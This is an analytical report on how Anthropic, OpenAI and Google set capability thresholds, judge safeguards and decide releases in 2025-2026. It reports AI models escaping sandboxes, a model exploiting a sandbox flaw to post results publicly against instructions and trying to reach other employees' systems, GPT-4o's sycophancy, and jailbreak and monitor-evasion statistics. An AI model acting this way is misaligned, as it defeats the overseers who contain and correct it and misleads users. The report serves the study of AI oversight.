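Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them can require delay, but they cover only models past its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

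Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. That is probably when the pressure to release is greatest, and Anthropic could then use the marginal-risk argument. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to pause.

### Does holding back alone reduce the risk?

The strongest argument for these clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve little. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the hospital example, withholding a second model wouldn't stop attackers who had already downloaded the first, but it could deprive the hospitals' security teams of a better defence. Anthropic said in its policy that this situation hadn't yet arisen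 but was likely enough to prepare for.

One problem is that two companies can each use the other as an excuse to release. Suppose they finish equally capable models in the same week, and each expects the other to publish its weights. Each can say that its own release adds no harm, yet together the releases add $5 million of harm a year. OpenAI's clause guards against this by requiring that the other company's release be confirmed. Anthropic's commitments to delay depend partly on what competitors will "soon develop", so a forecast about a rival could be enough to free Anthropic from those commitments.

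Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose ten companies publish weights one after another, and each model raises attackers' success by 0.01 percentage points over the last. Each release adds $500,000 of yearly harm, which is under the $1 million limit, but together they add $5 million. OpenAI guards against this by using a fixed 2021 baseline to decide whether a model is at the High level in biology. But it loses some of that protection by counting rivals' current models when it judges the safeguards, so a model rated High could still get weaker safeguards.

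A release can also change what rivals do. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one company adopts weaker conditions, others come under pressure to match them. Restraint might spread in the same way. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could hold back its most capable models until the end of the year, unless OpenAI released a major upgrade or another company caught up. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, so any pause was short.

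A shared minimum would make it harder for companies to use a rival's lower standards as an excuse. OpenAI has called for international standards partly to solve such collective-action problems, and wants the discussions to cover both open and closed models, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

Until there is a shared minimum, companies can report the total risk as well as the marginal risk. In the hospital example, a second developer would then have to disclose the total risk of $5 million as well as the marginal risk of zero. Anthropic has made a similar promise to say when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

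## Once a capability threshold is crossed, when are the safeguards good enough?

Most safety frameworks specify when a developer must act, but not when its safeguards are good enough to proceed. A few set numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as OpenAI's fivefold speed-up in AI research or Anthropic's doubling. Hardly any set numerical standards for safeguards, although xAI's two required scores come close. A developer that pauses can therefore resume whenever it decides its safeguards are adequate.

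### "Sufficient" and "acceptable"

Whether safeguards are good enough depends on a few phrases. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. METR found commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before "appropriate mitigations" are ready. Ziosi and colleagues describe risk management in general as reducing risk to "an acceptable level". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with not posing "unacceptable risk".

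"Safe enough" and "acceptable risk" are defined in terms of each other. US nuclear regulators quantify acceptable risk, but AI developers have mostly adopted the term without a number.

"Sufficiently minimize" is also ambiguous. Suppose that safeguards cut the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack from 1% to 0.1%, and that six more months of work would cut it to 0.05%. The developer could say that 0.1% is sufficient and a critic could reply that the risk hasn't been minimized, and both would be using the phrase correctly.

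When it introduced the current wording, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what the phrase means in practice. The framework does set out a form of argument. Staff identify every plausible known route to severe harm, and must then support at least one claim that deals with each route. For misuse there are three possible claims:

- users can't get the dangerous help out of the model;
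- monitors will catch them before the harm reaches "an unacceptable scale";
- the people with access won't use the model that way.

OpenAI has a similar list for misaligned models, including claims that the model reliably follows instructions or that oversight would catch it if it didn't. But the framework doesn't specify how strong the support for any claim must be, and it doesn't define "unacceptable" here or elsewhere.

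*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes two objections to this. The first is that the standard would fit any level of danger equally well, since anyone would want safeguards to sufficiently minimize the risk at every level. The second is that a company could choose the claims that are easiest to support, because the standard requires only some unspecified subset of them. The right protections depend on who has access, so some flexibility in choosing them makes sense, but the standard could still specify how well they must work.

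### What developers count as evidence

Developers support their claims with several kinds of evidence, and each leaves a different gap.

| Evidence | What it measures | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | How often the model turns down a set of harmful requests | Whether attackers will find better requests |
| Red-teaming effort | The time and skill testers needed to get past the safeguards | Whether attackers have more of either |
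| Monitor detection rate | The share of known bad activity that a monitor catches | Whether anyone acts on the alert in time |
| Security level | The kinds of thief who should be unable to steal the weights | Misuse by ordinary customers |
| Expert judgement | How specialists weigh everything together | What would have changed their minds |

OpenAI proposes to measure red-teaming success against the resources used, which is more informative than a pass or fail. If skilled testers need 300 hours to get past the safeguards, a lone criminal may give up, but a state-backed group probably won't. The result is useful only if the developer has already said which of these attackers it intends to stop.

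A monitor's detection rate is informative only alongside its false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything catches every attack. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, ten of which seek dangerous help. A monitor that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 10,000 alerts a day, of which nine or ten are real. If staff can check only 500 alerts a day, chosen at random, they will find about one dangerous conversation every two days, out of twenty.

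Security comes closest to having a scale. RAND's scale ranks protections for model weights by the attackers they should withstand, from amateurs to the best-resourced states. OpenAI instead lists practices for its High standard, such as strict limits on staff access and regular outside audits. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that nobody can judge a level of security from principles like these. It favors evidence that competent testers tried a particular attack and failed.

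OpenAI also counts the record of earlier models, such as how often users got past their safeguards, as evidence. The same critique doubts that this record shows much about how a new model's safeguards would hold up against repeated attacks by a sophisticated team. It also questions behaviour tests, because a model trying to subvert its safeguards could act so rarely that testers never see it.

### A refusal rate of 91.5%

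OpenAI tested two models on cyber jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get round a model's refusals. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt were independent and no other safeguard blocked it, the chance of at least one success in ten tries would be about 59% for Astra (1 − 0.915¹⁰) and 99.5% for Sol (1 − 0.59¹⁰).

| | Requests refused | At least one success in ten tries |
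|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 99.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 59% |

Attempts to jailbreak Astra aren't independent. If they were, 59% of people who tried ten times would get past its refusals. If each jailbreak instead either always works or never does, an attacker who picks one at random and keeps repeating it has an 8.5% chance of ever succeeding, and one who learns a working jailbreak from someone else succeeds every time. The same refusal rate is therefore consistent with a success rate of 8.5%, 59% or 100%, depending on how attackers behave and what they share.

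Besides the model's refusals, OpenAI uses automated classifiers to detect abuse, refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky, and looks for misuse afterwards. If a second layer stopped 90% of whatever got past the model, the chance of success in ten tries would fall from 59% to about 8%. If OpenAI also closed an account the first time that layer caught it, the chance would fall to about 6%. Both figures assume that the two layers' errors are independent. But a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the classifier, in which case the second layer adds little.

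The rate also doesn't measure how useful the answers were to an attacker. The comparison between the two models is the most informative part. The share of requests that got through fell from 41% with Sol to 8.5% with Astra. If both models faced the same requests, this is good evidence that Astra's refusals are better than Sol's, but it can't show that they are good enough for a model with Astra's abilities.

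OpenAI's evidence about misalignment has a similar limit. OpenAI built tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement didn't give the number of tests, so readers can't work out how high Astra's true rate could be.

### When can paused work resume?

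The problem is worst at OpenAI's Critical level, where development must halt until the company has specified protections that meet a standard it had not published. A critic argued in August 2026 that this condition is circular because OpenAI both writes the standard and decides whether its safeguards meet it. The company could therefore follow the process correctly without outsiders learning anything about whether the model was safe.

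"Circular" is slightly too strong, because a demanding standard could supply what the wording leaves out. But the wording is also weak in that, read literally, it only requires OpenAI to *specify* adequate safeguards before continuing, not to build or test them. Another part of the framework does require working safeguards during development, and the test is whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

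The critic's main example was a pause that OpenAI had already ended without a published standard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had told it to post some results only on the company's internal chat service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on a public website as well. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal access to the model.

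OpenAI then trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that reviews a series of actions instead of one at a time. To test the monitor, the company replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access several weeks before it disclosed any of this on July 20.

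OpenAI didn't say how many situations it had replayed, what share of the misbehaviour the monitor caught, or what result would have kept the model offline. It did acknowledge that the model might not misbehave again in a replay, partly because of chance. A replay in which the model behaves well doesn't test whether the monitor can catch misbehaviour. Even if the model had misbehaved in 20 replays and the monitor had caught it every time, the monitor could still miss up to 14% of such cases.

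The "low-severity" label is also questionable. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' computing environments. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Little harm resulted, but that was partly because the attempts failed.

However, OpenAI restored only limited access, kept monitoring, and could pause access again. It reported no serious circumvention in the weeks that followed. Weaker evidence can be enough for a decision that is easy to reverse. But OpenAI restored access only for work done with the monitor running. A day after describing these safeguards, it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and said it had deliberately left the safeguards off during the evaluation in which the attack occurred, because it was testing hacking ability.

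Later evidence for OpenAI's monitoring is better. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack with its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the original breach. In September the system caught a real escape within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. A real incident is a stronger test than a replay, because nobody designed the monitor with that incident in mind. But an alert after 30 minutes is early only if the attack takes hours, and later models may attack faster.

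### Can the evidence be judged case by case?

OpenAI's documents imply that no fixed test can settle whether safeguards are adequate, so people have to weigh the evidence in each case. The Preparedness Framework cautions against treating its examples of safeguards as a definitive checklist. In its July account, the company said that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything a model might do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, staff reviewed each paused research job to decide which could safely resume.

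A good argument for this is that a developer can't write a rule for a failure nobody has imagined. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that there is no "settled science" of developing AI safely, so companies are improvising.

But a developer can judge each case separately and still say in advance what result would count as a failure, much as OpenAI sets indicative thresholds for its capability tests. In the July case, the developer could have said it would restore access only if the monitor caught, for example, 19 of 20 serious violations. If that had proved a bad test, the developer could have explained why and changed it.

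OpenAI came closer to this in August, after pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for good results. On August 18, while its largest planned run was still on hold, it outlined new security requirements. One was that a single compromised system should not be enough to give a model unauthorised internet access. An engineer can check that without any agreement about acceptable risk. On August 28, after putting the requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large run it had paused. It had also said that it wanted more evidence of good behaviour before proceeding, but it did not say how much.

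OpenAI was more precise about when to pause. If its monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. No published rule is as clear about what staff must establish before they resume it.

### A stricter bar for resuming

AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a stricter threshold for resuming than for pausing. Similarly, a thermostat turns the heating on and off at different temperatures so that small fluctuations don't keep flipping the switch.

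Suppose a developer pauses when its monitor misses more than 5% of staged attacks. It makes changes, but the monitor's true miss rate is still 6%. If the developer can resume after a test of 100 attacks with five or fewer misses, the monitor will pass by luck about 44% of the time. If the limit is two misses, the monitor will pass only about 6% of the time.

The stricter limit also makes sense because, if the developer paused after an incident, its earlier tests had probably missed something, and returning to the old pass mark would mean trusting those tests again. However, good safeguards will sometimes fail the stricter test. A monitor with a true miss rate of 3%, well within the original limit, would fail it about 58% of the time.

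Alaga and Schuett do not say which safeguards would be adequate for each dangerous ability. Their proposal would stop a developer from resuming on a borderline result, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

### OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case moves the burden of proof onto whoever wants to proceed. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

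On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and the summary by Zvi Mowshowitz, the documentation should cover:

- **Training:** how the developer checks its training material and avoids rewarding models for cheating.
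- **Behaviour:** how well the model does on alignment tests, and whether it recognises them as tests. Developers should set thresholds for this that block a run.
- **Containment:** how well the sandbox withstands attacks by the developer's own models.
- **Monitoring:** how the developer detects bad behaviour as it happens, and keeps records that a model can't alter.
- **Remaining risks and objections:** what could still go wrong, including the arguments of staff who disagree.

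The blocking thresholds may be the most important item, because they would work as minimum safety scores. A developer that published them before a run would answer much of the criticism in this section.

The approval requirements are also stronger than those in the 2025 framework, under which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't block a release. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers, including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run. Their performance reviews should take account of the safety case and how they respond to incidents. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

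OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody predicted. The September guidelines also cover only training with reinforcement learning, not when a model is safe enough for staff or customers to use.

Mowshowitz thought carrying out the whole list would be a great improvement, but doubted it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would give the board and technical staff vetoes too, so that the decision didn't rest with one level of management. He also wanted OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if something stopped it. Under that rule, the model's failed attempt in the July replay to reach other employees' systems would have counted.

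By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases. In reviews between stages, staff ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. The Safety Advisory Group may review their answer, and a board committee may oversee the process. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every research job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety justification. If the central control system fails, frontier research models stop producing output until it recovers. The default has therefore changed from continuing to stopping, but OpenAI still has not published a definition of "sufficient".

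An argument that safeguards are good enough is easier to check when it is divided into claims that could each turn out to be false. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator working with OpenAI, plans to assess four such claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting oversight, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. One well-documented attempt would refute the third claim, unlike a claim that the risk is "acceptable", which no single observation could refute.

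On December 1, 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies across the industry show that their safeguards are adequate before their models pass each agreed limit on ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. This is a sensible place to start, since much of the other evidence depends on that monitoring.

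The proposal is more specific about measuring ability than measuring safeguards. OpenAI suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although its chief scientist accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies. OpenAI hasn't proposed a score for monitoring or said who would enforce the limits.

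## Which releases went ahead after a threshold was reached or a warning was raised?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models in 2025 and 2026 after finding that the models had reached a threshold, or might have. Anthropic and OpenAI usually announced the finding and the launch on the same day, with new safeguards already running, so outsiders can't tell whether, or for how long, a finding delayed a launch.

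### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In 2025 Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until then, all its models had run under ASL-2, which meant training them to refuse dangerous requests and protecting them against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 was for models that could "significantly assist" people with a basic science background in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required defences against persistent misuse and against theft by sophisticated groups other than states.

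Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company hadn't determined whether the model needed them, but couldn't rule it out. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried.

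The closest thing to a passing score came from a trial on acquiring biological weapons. *Claude 4*, an online summary of the system card, reports that participants without the model scored 25% on average and those with Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8. (This is a different trial from the one in which the figure for Opus 4 was 1.82.) Both averages had a margin of 13 points either way, so the trial couldn't reliably show whether the model was above or below the threshold. Applying the threshold mechanically would have cleared Opus 4, but Anthropic decided that 2.53 was too close and added the safeguards.

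The threshold also separated two models. Claude Sonnet 4, launched on the same day, reached only 1.70 in the trial and stayed under ASL-2.

In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the worry was that a novice terrorist could make a far more destructive weapon. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, questioned how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether such tests measure that risk at all.

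Three things changed for Opus 4:

- Separate AI models now screened requests and answers as they came in, at first only for help with biological weapons.
- Anthropic offered rewards to researchers who found a universal jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets past the safeguards.
- Anthropic put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file.

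After launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model whether or not tests showed a need, and began preparing. That gave it about three months before the launch of Opus 4, and it reported no delay. But eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the new version extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it made the standard easier to meet.

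### OpenAI's first High rating in biology

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks. It was the first launch that the company treated as High in biology and chemistry. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But OpenAI's earlier models had been close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model past it.

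The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the model on ten very hard questions that required finding obscure publications. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. On difficult virology questions, it did no better than o3. Seven other experts found that it could save a trained researcher days of work, but that its mistakes could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months.

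OpenAI also gave people from other scientific fields a quiz on making two biological agents. On abrin, a plant poison, participants averaged 50.5% with the model and 44.7% without it. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9% with the model and 37.8% without it. These results make a large effect unlikely, but OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large one. Participants also used a version of the product with safeguards, so the quiz did not test the model's full ability.

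OpenAI treated the model as High, so it had to argue that its safeguards were good enough. It monitored all of the product's traffic with a fast filter that picked out anything about biology and a slower model that then checked whether the answer was safe to show. It also banned users who sought dangerous help. OpenAI mainly argued that an attacker would need to question the model for weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice.

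Outside testers found vulnerabilities before the launch. AISI found seven universal attacks, all of which OpenAI patched. FAR.AI, a safety research group, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours. It warned that the system relied so heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use that the monitoring could become a single point of failure. It still thought the product was harder to misuse for biology than comparable models it had tested.

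### OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity

In November 2025 OpenAI predicted that its models would soon reach the High level in cybersecurity. On February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in that area.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests with cutoffs, one for each skill OpenAI had found in past attacks that caused severe harm. A model had to pass all three before OpenAI would consider it High, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass them all.

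| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | Finding and using security flaws | No material difference | No material difference |
| CVE-Bench | Attacking web applications consistently | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Complete attacks on simulated networks | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI said the older model had fallen short on consistency, which CVE-Bench is meant to measure. OpenAI ran 34 of the CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gap between 87% and 90% is about three runs out of 102. If the cutoff fell in that gap, either model could easily have landed on the other side by chance. The improvement on Cyber Range is more convincing, although a scenario counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

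Irregular, an outside security lab, got less alarming results. The model did better than its predecessor at simulated network attacks but slightly worse at finding and exploiting flaws, and it solved none of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out High capability, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the model "hits" High, according to Fortune (2026).

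OpenAI let anyone with an account use the model's advanced hacking skills by default, subject to monitoring. Heavy users of the riskier skills had to verify their identity to keep access. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the system also redirected some high-risk requests to an older, less capable model.

To test these safeguards, red-teamers spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor that judges whether requests and answers are dangerous. They found six complete universal jailbreaks and 14 partial ones. In about ten hours, AISI built a universal jailbreak that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 attempts at each request. OpenAI decided that the red-teamers' jailbreaks were "not blocking" because of their nature and the other layers of protection, and promised to fix them.

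This was looser than OpenAI's approach to ChatGPT agent, when it patched AISI's attacks. It may have been reasonable, since security teams need many of the same skills as attackers, and an answer about hacking that gets past the safeguards is usually less dangerous than one about a pathogen. But OpenAI didn't say how many jailbreaks, or how serious, would have blocked the launch.

OpenAI also released the model without the full safeguards for internal use that its framework appeared to require. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only for models that could also work alone for long periods. Critics have disputed this reading.

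The High rating has since become routine. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT for free and paying users in August 2026, it treated the new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google first reported an alert in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The model had reached the alert threshold for hacking, which sits below the company's Critical Capability Level. An early version solved 4 of 12 hard challenges and 11 of 28 medium ones on Google's main test. Google didn't publish the score that set off the alert. It concluded that the model was still below the critical level, but planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards.

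The early version had been available since March 25, 2025, so people were already using the model when outsiders learned of the alert. Google published its first safety report on the model weeks after that release, and an AI governance expert called the report "meager" and "worrisome", according to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*.

Gemini 3 Pro reached the same alert in November 2025. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Because the model had solved nearly all of these challenges, Google relied on preliminary results from a harder test that simulates whole attacks. The model solved none of that test's 13 challenges from start to finish, so Google judged it to be below the critical level and released it. Gemini 3.1 Pro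 reached the alert but not the critical level in February 2026, according to a passage from its model card reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses such documents.

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which reasons for longer than the standard model, reached Google's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025. Google at first couldn't rule out that it had reached the critical level too, but later decided that it hadn't. The company then revised its framework to estimate real-world harm more directly. Under the revised framework, the newer Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold, although it had improved on some biology tests. Google kept its safeguards in place anyway. The new method may well be better, but because the method changed between the two models, the missing alert isn't evidence that the newer one was less dangerous.

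Google couldn't rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached several thresholds, and it released the model more cautiously. It announced the model on September 30, 2026, but at first gave access only to trusted cybersecurity defenders, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model*. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reports that those defenders and Google's own teams could use a version without the usual limits on hacking. Google planned to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and weapons misuse before opening the model to paying developers and subscribers, and then to everyone else.

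Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is 217 pages long, far longer than the company's earlier reports. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the length but complained that he often couldn't tell what the scores meant.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

In February 2026, months before Anthropic said it had met an AI research threshold, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the one in its older policy. It admitted that this was getting harder to show and involved more subjective judgement than it liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5.

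Two weeks later, a new policy replaced that threshold with the current one, a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Anthropic said in its November 10, 2026 filing that it had met the current threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress.

Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research.

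METR's estimate supports the filing but isn't conclusive. Progress on well-specified tasks may be faster than progress overall, because work with a clear goal is easier for AI to practise and check. METR's comparison period also may not match the baseline in Anthropic's policy, which is progress without significant help from AI. Readers can't examine the estimate closely, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its publication could help other developers speed up. METR also criticised Anthropic's August Risk Report for understating the acceleration.

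Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, meeting the threshold triggered outside review, logging and security work, but didn't require the company to stop anything. The policy's conditional promises to delay cover only models past the threshold, and Anthropic hadn't classified its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as past it. In April, Anthropic had added a line saying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it kept its models on sale.

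### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a case from ordinary product testing and involved no threshold for catastrophic risk. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong.

The update had done well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. The company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update.

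OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25. By April 27 it had seen enough complaints to change the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said launching the update had been the wrong decision. One likely cause of the complaints was that the update had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can reward flattery.

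OpenAI then announced changes to how it decides on launches:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, as well as its safety test results.
- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality could block a launch, even if OpenAI couldn't measure them precisely and user tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to people trying the model by hand, and let some users volunteer to test updates early.
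- It would add sycophancy to its release tests.

OpenAI gave no passing score for any of these. But the second change allowed a tester's doubts to outweigh a good score, and in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour.

### What the thresholds changed

| Case | The line | Shown or not ruled out? | What changed | Time to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Help for people with basic science training to make weapons | Not ruled out | Live filters, tighter security | Same day |
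| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology | Not ruled out | Monitoring of all traffic, bans | Same day |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity | Not ruled out, after passing three tests | Monitoring, identity checks | Same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Alert threshold for hacking | Alert shown, critical level judged not reached | More frequent tests, faster work on safeguards | Already released |
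| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Alert threshold for hacking | Alert shown, critical level judged not reached | Existing safeguards continued | Same month |
| Gemini 4 Argon, autumn 2026 | Several thresholds | Not ruled out | Trusted defenders first, stronger safeguards | In stages from September 30 |
| Anthropic's AI research, November 2026 | Twice the rate of progress | Expected, not observed | Outside review, logging, security work | Models already on sale |
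| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | None for sycophancy | Testers had doubts, which users confirmed | Update withdrawn, launch criteria changed | Rollback began three days after full release |

Where a capability threshold was involved, the companies acted without claiming proof that a model had crossed it. The thresholds changed how the models were released, as most of these thresholds were written to do.

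Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters, and that some other companies then built similar ones for biology. That is plausible, but nobody knows which safeguards the companies would have added without a threshold, since they also had customers, governments and their own reputations to consider.

There is little outside confirmation of these cases. No independent body has confirmed that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, or that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's alert threshold, whose value is unpublished. Google reported that outside testers, whom it didn't name, reached findings similar to its own on Gemini 3 Pro. Named organisations tested both of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI published their results in its own system cards, and none of them judged whether the models counted as High. Any user could see GPT-4o's flattery, but the account of the testers' doubts comes only from OpenAI. METR's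 assessment of Anthropic is the exception, because METR had access to internal data and published its own conclusion.

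## Which releases were delayed, restricted or cancelled?

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a published threshold delaying a release. Nearly four weeks before the launch, OpenAI announced that the model might have crossed a threshold, so outsiders can see what the company did in between.

### GPT-6 Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI's tests showed that Astra was much better at coding and hacking than earlier models. On the night of August 6 the company concluded that it couldn't rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it said so publicly the next day. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then did the following:

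- It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access.
- It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, so that staff could interrupt risky activity.
- It expanded its tests of the safeguards planned for release.
- It promised to have government agencies and some AI safety organisations test the model.

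Work that already met the requirements continued. On August 18, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

The company spent the rest of August gathering evidence about the rating. It had rebuilt ExploitBench in case leaked answers explained Astra's perfect score. On the new version, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two flaws that the software's maintainers didn't know about. Leaked answers can't explain those two, since none had been published. The company also relied on the expert tests of a hardened browser and operating system.

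OpenAI ran the new test on the less restricted version of Astra meant for approved security teams. The results therefore show what the model could do, not what an ordinary customer could get from it.

In an announcement on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and said that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt development at that level until it has specified suitable protections, but it had already judged the protections adequate when it formally applied the rating. The slowdown began on August 7, when OpenAI was still unsure whether Astra was at the Critical level, and was narrower than the halt in the framework because some training and testing of the model continued.

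OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying subscribers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, and other security teams were to get access later.

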